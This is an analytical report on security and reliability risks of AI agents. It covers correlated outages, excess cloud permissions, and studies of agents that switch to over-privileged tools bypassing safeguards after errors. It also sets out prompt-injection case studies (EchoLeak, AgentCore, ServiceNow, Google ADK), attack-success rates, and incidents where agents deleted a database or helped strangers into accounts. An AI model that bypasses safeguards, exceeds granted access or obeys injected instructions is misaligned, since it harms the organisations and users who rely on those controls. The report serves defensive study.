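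An error rate of 25% affects an agent much more than a person asking a single question. A 20-step refund that makes one model request per step would succeed only 0.3% of the time (0.75^20 = 0.003) if requests failed independently and the agent never retried. Allowing one retry per request would raise this to about 28%. The agent may also stop halfway, for example after marking the refund as paid but before sending the money.

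A second supplier is the usual safeguard against an outage, but ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages at once on 3 September 2026. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) compared the suppliers' incident records and found that all three services were affected for the same 93 minutes. The overlap was probably shorter for many users, because OpenAI introduced a first fix after about 34 minutes, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Grok's outage was the longest, at 3 hours and 37 minutes. 9to5Google reported that the coding agent Cursor also failed, and that its maker blamed the Claude and Grok outages.

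No supplier has confirmed a common cause, but two of the outages may be linked. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, had an outage at its data centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners". ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* points out that Anthropic, which makes Claude, had agreed in May to rent all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre. Anthropic blamed an unspecified infrastructure problem. OpenAI blamed a routing error, while some people online suspected that Claude and Grok users had switched to ChatGPT and overloaded it. If they were right, the other outages caused ChatGPT's without any shared equipment.

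If three suppliers are each unavailable 1% of the time and fail independently, all three will be down together for about 32 seconds a year. At 3% each, they will be down together for about 14 minutes a year. An overlap of 93 minutes in one morning is therefore surprising, but it is weak evidence that the failures were linked, because it is a single event that people noticed for being striking. Companies that use the same model may also share its mistakes, even when the service is running normally.

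Ticong recommends that companies test a fallback by removing the main model from a task and checking that employees can finish it without new permissions or help from engineers. Such a fallback needs its own credentials and access to the same data, which gives attackers another target. If a company instead arranges this access during an outage, someone in a hurry is likely to grant too much.

### The case for and against a central gateway

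A gateway that handles requests from all of a company's agents can apply one rule to every request, such as a ban on sending customer data to a certain supplier. If tool calls pass through it too, it can keep a single log, which would help a company like the wholesaler whose records are scattered across several systems. An administrator can use it to cut off a misbehaving agent in one step. If a model supplier has an outage, the gateway can switch agents to another.

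The drawback is that the company then depends on the gateway instead of on each supplier. If the gateway stops, every agent stops, unless the company lets requests go around it, in which case the agents keep working without the gateway's rules. A mistake in a rule also applies to every agent at once.

Keeping all the keys in one gateway makes a theft larger but may make it shorter. Suppose a company has 20 agents with five keys each. If each agent stores its own, a thief who breaks into one gets five keys, whereas a thief who breaks into the gateway gets 100. The company needs ten days to trace and replace the scattered keys, but can revoke the gateway's keys as soon as it notices the theft. Five keys for ten days is the same exposure as 100 keys for half a day, so if the two thefts are equally likely, the gateway is better only if the company notices within half a day. Drift's customers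 had to wait twelve days. The comparison also understates the harm from a gateway theft, because a thief can copy a database in far less than half a day and revoking a key does not bring the data back.

The case for centralising rules and logs is much stronger than the case for centralising key storage, and a company can do the first without the second. Credential brokers, for example, separate the decision to grant access from the storage of keys.

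### What financial regulators require

A financial regulator has to care about a year in which 700 firms fail together, even if no single firm has to. In a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, outside suppliers' AI was in 53% of the systems that mattered most to firms, up from 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of these outside systems, compared with 77% for systems built in-house, and 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts. In August 2026, Andrew Bailey, chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system, urged firms and technology suppliers to prepare for disruption across "shared technology dependencies" (Martin, 2026, *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*).

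In the UK, the Treasury can designate a supplier as a critical third party, and three regulators then jointly oversee its services to financial firms. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four, from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. Oversight began on 13 July 2026. These suppliers must manage risks to their critical services and communicate promptly with regulators and customers, especially during major incidents. They must also submit an annual self-assessment, according to the law firm Linklaters. Banks and insurers remain responsible for checking their suppliers and planning for one to fail.

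The EU has a similar system under its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. EU authorities designated 19 suppliers as critical in November 2025. The authorities can demand information from these suppliers, inspect them and issue recommendations, and the law allows fines in some circumstances. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that officials at a conference on 2 December 2026 expected specialist AI developers to qualify as critical suppliers in future, but gave no timetable.

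OpenAI and Anthropic are on neither list. In January 2026, a UK parliamentary committee called for the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*. There was a case for starting with the cloud companies. In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the three largest cloud providers accounted for 73% of the cloud providers that firms reported, while the three largest model providers accounted for 44% of the model providers. A data centre failure can also disrupt several model suppliers at once.

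Lists of very large suppliers would probably have missed both Drift and LiteLLM. The EU authorities began their selection of critical providers with registers of financial firms' technology contracts, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). A bank would record a contract with Salesloft, but it might have no contract for a package that other software installed automatically.

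## What do cloud studies show about excess access, and do agents repeat the pattern?

Companies that rent computers and storage from a cloud provider often give their programs far more access than the programs use, and early evidence suggests a similar pattern with AI agents. The best-documented example of the harm this can cause is the 2019 breach of the American bank Capital One, in which one intruder copied personal data about 106 million people.

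### The Capital One breach

Capital One was one of the first banks to move its systems into the cloud. It stored customer data on Amazon Web Services (AWS) in containers called buckets. A firewall filtered requests from the internet. Each program had a role, a named set of permissions that determined which buckets it could open. The bank also encrypted its data and kept logs of access.

*A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, by Neto, Madnick and colleagues, reconstructs the breach from court documents and the bank's statements. A misconfigured firewall let an outsider obtain the credentials of a role. The role's name suggests it belonged to the firewall, which has no obvious need to read credit card applications. The credentials nevertheless gave access to more than 700 storage buckets, and on 22 March 2019 the intruder copied nearly 30 GB of data.

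| Layer | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Keep outsiders' commands away from internal servers | A configuration mistake let them through |
| Role permissions | Limit each program to the data it needs | The role gave access to more than 700 buckets |
| Encryption | Make copied files unreadable | The intruder's access also decrypted the data |
| Logs | Reveal an intrusion in time to stop it | The logs recorded the intrusion, but nobody at the bank noticed |

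The bank appeared to have four layers of defence, but the credentials got the intruder past both the role's permissions and the encryption, so those two layers shared a common cause of failure. The server was also a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. If the role had granted only the permissions a firewall needs, the same configuration mistake would probably have exposed very little.

Capital One reported that the stolen data included about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 linked bank account numbers and 1 million Canadian Social Insurance numbers. The bank learned of the theft almost four months later, when a stranger emailed to say its data was on a public website. Its regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2020), fined it $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud and for correcting the problems too slowly.

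The evidence that the role was too broad comes from the court documents rather than the regulator. The findings in the OCC's *Consent Order* (2020), which the bank neither admitted nor denied, criticise its network controls, data loss protection and handling of alerts. They also fault its internal auditors for missing numerous weaknesses, but they do not mention the role. The role still seems too broad, because it is hard to see why a firewall would need access to 700 buckets.

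Capital One had adopted a widely used security framework from the US standards agency NIST, whose controls include least privilege. Neto and colleagues argue that the bank followed the framework's requirement to manage credentials but did not apply least privilege. An auditor could therefore have found a working system of roles and permissions without learning that one role gave access to almost anything.

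### How large is the permission gap?

Several studies have measured the permission gap across many programs at once.

| Finding | Published | Sample | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identities used 1% of their permissions | 2023 | Accounts of people and programs in several clouds | Microsoft, in a post about new features of its identity product |
| 99.8% of workflows had excess permissions | 2022 | 447,000 GitHub workflows | Academic researchers |
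| 47.7% of applications had excess permissions | 2026 | 789 open-source AWS applications, collected in October 2025 | Academic researchers, with a tool they built |

The two older figures, which Parkinson and colleagues cite in their paper on least privilege for agents, are now out of date. A GitHub workflow is an automated routine that, for example, tests a program whenever someone changes its code. The 99.8% of workflows with too much access probably got it from a generous default setting that almost nobody changed, rather than from 447,000 separate misjudgements.

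The newest figures come from Yeboah-Duako and Datta's *Permissions on the Loose* (2026), a study of serverless applications, which consist of small functions that the cloud provider runs on demand. Their tool finds every request to a cloud service in an application's source code, looks up the permissions those requests need and compares them with the permissions the developer granted. Developers granted a median of nine permissions, but the median number needed was one.

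One of the applications manages a list of tasks. Its five functions share a policy with six permissions, but each function needs only one. The function that displays the list can therefore also delete tasks, and an attacker who took it over could destroy every record. Separate policies would remove five of each function's six permissions without affecting what the application does.

In 699 of the 789 applications in the sample, a single policy covered every function, and only 52 applications relied entirely on separate policies. Many policies also contained wildcards, symbols that stand for a whole group of permissions or resources. For example, one wildcard can grant all 106 operations on AWS's storage service. Nearly a quarter of the applications used wildcards for operations, and 45% had one that covered every resource in the account. Yeboah-Duako and Datta attribute the exposure of Capital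 One's 700 buckets to a wildcard of this kind.

Wildcards also make the headline percentages hard to interpret, because a few very broad grants can dominate the total. Together, the 789 applications had 538,390 permissions and needed 1,896, or less than 0.4%. That share is even lower than Microsoft's 1%, although slightly more than half of the applications had no excess permissions. Suppose nine programs each have the one permission they need, while a tenth also needs one but has 1,000. The ten programs use 10 of their 1,009 permissions, or about 1%, even though nine of them follow least privilege.

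The share of programs with excess access is therefore more informative than the share of permissions they use. But 47.7% is not a reliable estimate for companies' private systems, because the sample contains only public projects that declared their permissions alongside their code. Some of these may be demonstrations that nobody runs with real data. The tool works by reading code, so it can also miss permissions that a program needs indirectly, although it is designed to correct for this.

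### Why excess access persists

People complain about too little access but not about too much, as with the faulty protection that Saltzer and Schroeder described. A developer with a deadline therefore has good reason to use a wildcard, especially because cloud platforms offer hundreds of services and do not fully document which permissions each operation needs.

The gap also grows when a company leaves its permissions unchanged. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning* (2022) describes how employees change jobs and projects end, so a policy that once fitted becomes too broad. Cloud providers sometimes split a broad permission into several narrow ones, but existing policies keep the broad version until someone rewrites them. Providers can also add permissions by mistake to the ready-made policies that companies use. Yeboah-Duako and Datta report that in December 2021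 AWS changed the policy for its own support service and mistakenly let the service read customers' stored files, when it had meant to show only information about the files.

Researchers and cloud companies have tried to automate the trimming. D'Antoni and colleagues (2024) worked on automatically reducing the privileges in cloud policies, according to *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring in Cloud Environments* (2026). AWS has a tool that shows when someone last used a permission and can write a narrower policy based on a user's recent activity. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) recommends using it regularly but warns that the new policy may be too strict, since recent activity does not include tasks that come up once a year. The method in the 2022 paper left old policies unedited to avoid introducing errors, and instead added a second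 policy that requests also had to satisfy.

Such caution is reasonable. Suppose an administrator finds 100 permissions that nobody has used for a year. For each, there is a 1 in 100 chance that somebody will need it during the next year, perhaps to restore a backup. If these needs are independent, the chance that removing all 100 permissions will break something is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 0.63

An administrator who broke something by removing access would be blamed, but would get no credit for preventing a breach. Leaving the access in place may therefore be sensible for the administrator even if it is bad for the company.

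In a 2026 report by the identity security company Delinea, which O'Reilly describes, 74% of organisations said programs and agents needed permanent access to keep their services running, and 59% said they had no workable alternative. Long-lived credentials (34%) were about twice as common as access granted only when a task needs it (16%).

### Agents that nobody removed

Companies are now connecting agents to systems where permanent access is already normal. In the CyberArk survey, only 1% of practitioners had fully moved away from permanent access. The survey covered powerful access in general, so it doesn't show what access agents themselves have.

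More direct evidence comes from the security company Arrakis, which examined thousands of agents in its customers' working systems over 12 weeks. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about 76% of the agents that were switched on had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. These idle agents still had their credentials and connections. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, said that nobody removes an unused agent's access "because in most companies nobody owns it".

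The 60-day figure probably overstates the problem. An agent that prepares a quarterly report runs about every 91 days, so on a random day there is a 34% chance that its last run was more than 60 days ago. More than two in five agents had done nothing for 180 days, a period long enough to exclude quarterly agents, although the figure would still include some that run once a year.

According to Pogorelec, someone outside the organisation could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents, because those agents did not check who had sent the request. If the proportions apply across the sample, nearly one enabled agent in five was both dormant and open to outsiders. Also, 19% of all the agents used keys that never expired and were written directly into their settings.

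Companies should find dormant agents easier to deal with than excess permissions. An administrator who cuts back an active program's permissions has to work out which ones it will still need, but can remove all access from an agent that has no remaining task. The difficulty is finding the agent and someone with the authority to retire it. O'Reilly cites a 2026 report by the security company Netwrix in which 76% of organisations did not fully govern or monitor their non-human accounts, including those of AI agents.

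### Choosing the more powerful tool

Active agents can also use more authority than a task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens in 544 simulated tasks. In one task, an agent has to record an employee's new manager. Three ordinary tools make the change through the personnel system, which checks and logs it. Three others are more powerful and bypass those safeguards, for example by writing directly to the database. Any of the six can complete the task, so the agent never needs a more powerful one.

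Each ordinary tool in the test fails the first time the agent calls it, with a temporary error such as a service being down for maintenance, and works the second time. A model's rate is the share of tasks in which it used a powerful tool before trying every ordinary one. The rate was above 30% for 6 of the 11 models. It was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

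The errors strongly affected GPT-5.2's choice of tools. It chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures reduce a model's confidence in the ordinary tools. People under pressure do something similar when they ask an administrator to grant full access.

Training models to refuse harmful requests had little effect on which tools the models chose. After such training, the small model Ministral-8B refused about 80% of harmful requests, up from none, but it still chose an unnecessarily powerful tool 62.5% of the time, down from 68.8%. For another small model, the rate rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is not surprising, since a request to record an employee's new manager is not harmful.

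A later experiment suggests that the published rates undercount the use of powerful tools. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the 544 tasks on eight models. They point out that the original measure doesn't count the use of a powerful tool if the agent has already tried each ordinary tool once, even though a second try would have worked. Kimi K2.5 scored 18% on the original measure but used a powerful tool at some point in 87% of the tasks.

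On the other hand, real tools do not fail on every first call. When nothing failed, two of the smaller models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, used a powerful tool in only 8.1% and 6.1% of the tasks. With the errors, Qwen3-30B-A3B did so in 87.7%. If the ordinary tools failed in this way in 1 task out of 50, its overall rate would be about 8%:

0.98 × 6.1% + 0.02 × 87.7% = 7.7%

This average doesn't show the effect of a common cause. An outage can make the ordinary tools fail for all of a company's agents at once, and many of them might then turn to more powerful tools within the same hour. Employees would probably be too busy with the outage to notice.

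### Does it help to show agents how powerful a tool is?

Parkinson and colleagues tested this by labelling each tool's description with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. In another version, the agent had no labels but was told to use the least powerful tool that would do, and to retry tools at the same level before moving to a stronger one. A further version used both the labels and the instruction. The table shows how often five of the models completed a task without using a powerful tool.

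| Model | No help | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

Labels mostly delayed the agents' use of powerful tools. With labels, Qwen3.5-397B was 19.3 percentage points less likely to use a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones, the largest improvement for any model, but 15.1 points more likely to use one afterwards. The instruction was more effective, probably because agents following it would retry, and retrying succeeds in this test. Such an instruction might help less where the ordinary tool stays broken.

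Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed few tasks for a different reason. It usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately not used the powerful tools. Even without labels or an instruction, it used a powerful tool in only 7.9% of the tasks. Many companies would prefer an unfinished task to one finished by bypassing their safeguards, so a low score in the table is not always a bad result.

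The researchers also tried labels that gave a tool's typical response time. These did not reduce any model's use of powerful tools, so the benefit came from the information about privilege and not from a longer description. In a smaller test, the privilege labels kept most of their effect when 30% of their numbers were random. Labels can be useful even if they contain some accidental errors. This also suggests that anyone able to alter the labels could steer an agent towards the wrong tool.

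Training a model to prefer less powerful tools produces larger gains. Yang and colleagues reduced Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% this way. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained another small model on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. The share of attempts that succeeded but used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%, while the share that succeeded safely rose from 64% to 98%. These results come from the best of three training runs, on tasks the researchers wrote themselves. In a shorter test, the models from the other two runs succeeded safely only about 86% of the time.

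More capable models still have this problem. Tu and Tu describe FORTIS, a separate test of ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which also found substantial use of excess authority. The models made more errors when requests were incomplete or vague, as employees' requests often are.

Neither research team regards a well-behaved model as a replacement for enforced permissions. The label tests did not include an attacker, and a prompt injection that diverts an agent to the wrong task might also make it ignore a label.

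### Who produced the figures

Microsoft, CyberArk, Delinea, Netwrix and Arrakis all sell products that manage or protect access, so alarming figures help them sell. They also choose what to count. Arrakis could describe 76% of agents as dormant using a 60-day cutoff, or 44% using a 180-day cutoff. It sampled its own customers, who may have bought its product because they had lost track of their agents. Surveys also record opinions, so the 74% of organisations that said permanent access is necessary may be wrong.

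Academic researchers have less to gain from sales than vendors do, although large problems are easier to publish and several of the teams were also presenting a remedy. Their results generally support the vendors' claim that excess access exists, but are more mixed on its extent. Nearly half of the applications in the newest cloud study had too many permissions, and the AI models' rates ranged from almost zero to about two thirds.

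The evidence is weaker for agents than for cloud software. The academic tests of agents used simulated tools and scripted errors, while the figures for agents in real companies come mainly from vendors. An independent study of which permissions companies' agents have and which they use would be more informative than another survey.

### Has an unused permission harmed anyone?

Most unused permissions will never cause harm. The right to delete a customer database matters more than a thousand rights to read public price lists, so the number of excess permissions is a poor guide to how much safety margin remains. A company that tried to remove them all would spend a lot of effort and break some useful programs.

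This is a good argument for removing the most dangerous permissions first, but not for removing none. Suppose a role like Capital One's has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of leading to a similar breach. Counting only the $80 million fine, the expected cost is $80,000 a year, probably much more than narrowing the role would cost. Capital One's role presumably did no harm either until an intruder obtained its credentials.

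Unused permissions are also less likely to stay unused when an agent has them. A conventional program uses only the permissions its code calls for, so the excess normally matters only if an attacker takes over the program or a programmer makes a mistake. An agent chooses its tools for each task, and a temporary error may be enough to make it choose one it has not used for months.

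## What have researchers shown can be reached through an agent's access?

Security researchers have used AI agents in products from Microsoft, Amazon, ServiceNow and Google to reach data or credentials that should have been inaccessible to an attacker. They reported each flaw to the company. These demonstrations show what an agent's access can expose, and large public competitions give some idea of how often attacks succeed.

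| Where the agent worked | Whose authority the attack used | What it reached | Layer that should have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The employee who asked Copilot a question | Emails and files that the employee could open | Separation of outside email from internal documents |
| Amazon's AgentCore | The role that a customer gave to the agent's sandbox | Temporary cloud credentials | A check on the agent's input, then narrow permissions for the role |
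| ServiceNow's Now Assist | The administrator who started the agent | A support ticket that the attacker could not open | Separation of weak agents from powerful ones |
| A Google code repository | A trusted account that the public agent used | An agent reserved for maintainers, and its token | A gate that another agent could not open |

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security company Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and documents. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case. An outsider sent an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot read the email together with internal material, and confidential information went to the outsider's server. The employee did not have to click on anything, and Copilot's answer gave no sign of the theft. *Trust No AI* (2024)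 describes an earlier attack on the same product that needed the employee to click a link.

Copilot could read only what the employee could read, so every permission check passed. The stranger had no account at the company but used the employee's access through Copilot. This makes Copilot a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

Microsoft also had a filter that looked for injected instructions in incoming text, another that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a browser rule that blocked connections to unapproved sites. Aim Security got past all three, although they were different technologies with no obvious shared component. Diversity helped little because the researchers could work on each safeguard in turn until they found a way past it. Multiplying failure probabilities assumes that each layer faces the attack once, with a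 fixed chance of failing. Against someone with months to prepare, each chance may be close to 1, and persistence then has much the same effect as a common cause of failure.

Reddy and Gujral suggest keeping outside email separate from internal documents, although they accept that Copilot might then miss relevant information. Microsoft fixed the flaw in its service in May 2025, a month before it became public, and customers did not have to do anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

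Microsoft said it knew of no attacker who had used EchoLeak against a customer. Microsoft runs Copilot and can presumably search its own records, so its statement is stronger evidence than a customer's would be. The same paper describes a flaw that a customer could have missed. ShadowLeak, which was similar to EchoLeak, affected ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user connected it to Gmail. The stolen data left from the service's own servers, so a victim's employer might have found no trace in its logs.

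### The credentials inside the sandbox

Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, includes a sandbox where an agent can run code without affecting other systems. If the code needs company data, the customer can give the sandbox a role like the one in the Capital One breach.

Smith (2026), in *A Package Name Was All It Took*, reports that Sergio Garcia of the security company BeyondTrust obtained such a role's temporary credentials by controlling only the name of a software package that the agent was to install. Amazon released a fix in April 2026, Garcia found a way around it, and Amazon released a second fix in July. Customers install the flawed library themselves, so unlike Microsoft's repair of Copilot, the fix protects only companies that update.

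An analyst told Smith, correctly, that "the sandbox held as it is designed to do", but the credentials were inside it. As at Capital One, the role determined what a thief could do with them, and a sandbox with no role had no credentials to steal. AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), its notice about the second flaw, also describes the attacker as an authenticated user. A stranger would first have had to get text to an agent or program that was already signed in.

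BeyondTrust (2026) found in March that the sandbox also did not fully block outgoing communication, although Amazon had advertised complete isolation. This left a route for sending out stolen data, which Amazon has since closed. In another analysis, BeyondTrust found that one cloud permission let its holder read the credentials of any AgentCore role without involving the agent or its language model, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have helped. BeyondTrust sells products that manage privileged access, so it has an interest in such findings, but Amazon confirmed both package-name flaws.

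### When one agent can set off another

ServiceNow makes software that companies use to handle IT requests. Its Now Assist agents can call one another to help with a task. AppOmni, which sells security for business software, tested the agents from an account that could create support tickets but not read other people's.

In one test on ServiceNow, a tester hid instructions in a ticket that an administrator's agent later read. That agent called a more powerful one, which copied a restricted ticket to a place where the tester could read it. In other tests, the agents gave the tester's account the administrator role. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The access rule on the restricted ticket stopped the tester from opening it directly, but it did not stop the agents, because they ran with the administrator's authority.

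The Hacker News reported in November 2025 that ServiceNow said the system worked as intended and had since made the risks clearer in its documentation. The defaults are still hard to defend, because agents in the same channel automatically joined the same team and could find one another, often without the administrator realising it. AppOmni recommends putting weak and powerful agents in separate teams and having a person supervise the powerful tools.

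In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) examined the public repository for Google's Agent Development Kit, which is software for building agents. One agent sorted proposed changes from anyone on the internet, and only trusted contributors could start the others. But the sorting agent posted comments from an account with trusted status, and the access check looked at which account had made the request. A stranger who deceived the sorting agent could therefore use it to start a powerful agent that was supposed to be closed to the public.

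The restricted agent's token could edit other people's comments and submit approvals. In a copy of the repository, Lisichkin used it to forge a record in which a person had asked for a review and an agent had found no problems. Google declined to pay a reward because the token could not add the malicious change to its code and a maintainer still had to do that, but it tightened the repository's security. Google was right that a separate check remained, but the maintainer would have been relying on a forged record, which made that check weaker.

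Soon after the first discovery, Google added two more agents with a similar weakness. These exposed a long-lived token and a key to a Google Cloud project, though Lisichkin could not establish how much access either gave. According to the OECD's *AI Agent-to-Agent Attack Exposes Security Flaws in Google's ADK for Python* (2026), Google deleted the vulnerable workflows and patched the flaws.

An administrator who reviewed any of these agents alone might have found its permissions reasonable. By itself, the public agent at Google could only comment on and label changes, but its authority also included whatever it could get another agent to do.

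### How often attacks succeed

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the first very large test of agents, a competition that the testing company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked 22 agents in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and healthcare. They made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000, or about 1 in 30, got an agent to violate its policies. Every agent failed repeatedly. Instructions planted in material that an agent read succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct requests in the chat.

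Newer models have since replaced those, as well as most of the 13 tested in a later competition, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* Participants in the later competition had a harder task, because in most scenarios they also had to make the agent hide the harmful action from its user. Of 272,000 attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had little to do with a model's general capability.

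Newer models resist prompt injection better. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark. Digital Applied (2026), summarising the same report, gives a success rate of 0.41% on coding tasks for attacks that adapted to the model's responses, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8.

The most recent figures cover models that anyone can download. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) compares the company's model, Beam, with ten others. In one of the two tests, each model faced 949 attacks, first without help and then with a short written reminder to treat tool results as data, not instructions.

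| Model | Attacks that succeeded | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% |

Failure rates vary widely between models, so a company's choice of model matters a great deal. The rates also depend on the tasks. Another model, Muse Glimmer, failed 3.0% of the time in this test and 17.0% in the second, which used the same attack.

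Reflection AI points out that a zero in the table does not mean a model is immune. A model with a true failure rate of 0.3% would resist all 949 independent attacks about 6% of the time. More importantly, every attack used the same fixed message template, which was not adapted to the model. Gray Swan also tested Beam with an automated attacker that could make up to 200 attempts in each scenario. Across prompt injection and three other kinds of attack, single attempts rarely worked, but the attacker could eventually succeed in most scenarios.

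### What a 1% success rate means

Repeated attempts make it more likely that an attack will get past a resistant model, just as they do with a detector that stops 95% of attacks. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is about 63% (1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63).

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
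| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | More than 99.9% |

If a model is made ten times more resistant, an attacker therefore needs about ten times as many attempts. This helps more against a person typing emails than against a program. If Anthropic's 0.41% is a rate per attempt, the same calculation gives a 56% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts.

Real attempts are not independent, so the calculation can be far off, as the second competition shows. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or roughly 324 in each. If every attempt had had an independent 0.5% chance, participants would have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios. They succeeded in 13. Participants may have concentrated on certain scenarios, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others. Even the hundredth attempt on a hard target may have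 almost no chance of success, in which case the formula overstates the danger.

The average success rate understates the danger once somebody has found an attack that works. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. For Claude Opus 4.5, that is about a hundred times the average rate. Attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. One such attack can therefore cause failures at many companies, including those that use a different supplier's model.

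Participants could also see the agent's response at once and adjust their next attempt, which a stranger who emails a company usually cannot do. A company may notice the first few attempts and block the sender. However, *AgentCanary* (2026) points out that text planted once on a web page or in a shared document gives the attacker another chance every time an agent reads it. The number of attempts then depends on how often the company's agents read that page or document.

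To compare models, a buyer needs both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, but developers do not always publish both. In a comparison by VentureBeat, one developer had reported how success changed between 1 and 200 attempts, while two others had not.

### From demonstrations to real use

These four cases do not show that most agents are this exposed, because researchers choose their targets and publish when they succeed. Nobody knows how many products they examined without finding anything. Companies have also repaired most of these flaws. The cases are better evidence about design, because in each one the attacker used authority that somebody had legitimately granted, as in the attack on GitHub users' private repositories, and repairing one filter does not change what the agent can reach.

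The number of attempts in the competitions is known, but those attempts are not a sample of real attacks either. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and warn against reading them as frequencies in real use. An attacker who can spread an attack over several turns might succeed more often.

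Chu (2026) reviewed 116 papers for *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions. In one such attack, an agent stores false information in its memory and uses it weeks later. A low attack success rate in a test that ends after one task is therefore weak evidence of how well an assistant that runs all year would resist attack.

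No public source has the numbers needed to estimate how often a company will suffer such an attack: how many agents read outside text, how many attackers try, and how many successful attacks go unnoticed. Reported incidents provide only part of this information because they leave out attacks that nobody detected or disclosed.

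## What has gone wrong in real organisations?

In 2026, AI agents gave strangers access to thousands of Instagram accounts, deleted a company's live database and broke into the systems of organisations unrelated to their tasks. These incidents cannot show how often agents fail, but they show which layers failed, which layer stopped the damage and how long it took anyone to notice.

### Meta's support assistant

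Meta used an AI support assistant to help people who were locked out of their accounts. The assistant, which Meta announced for all Facebook and Instagram accounts in March 2026, could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

A user could ask the assistant to email a password reset link. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, a bug stopped separate software from checking that the email address belonged to the account. People could therefore obtain reset links for accounts they did not own.

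A check on the requester's location also failed to stop the attackers, and no employee looked at the requests. Stack Overflow argues that a support worker would have become suspicious when a stranger tried to redirect a celebrity's email. Users who had lost their accounts told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a human, which probably also made the problem harder for Meta to discover.

If a user had switched on two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity such as a code from the user's phone, a new password alone was still not enough to log in. This protection was independent of the email check, so the bug did not weaken it, but Meta had made it optional.

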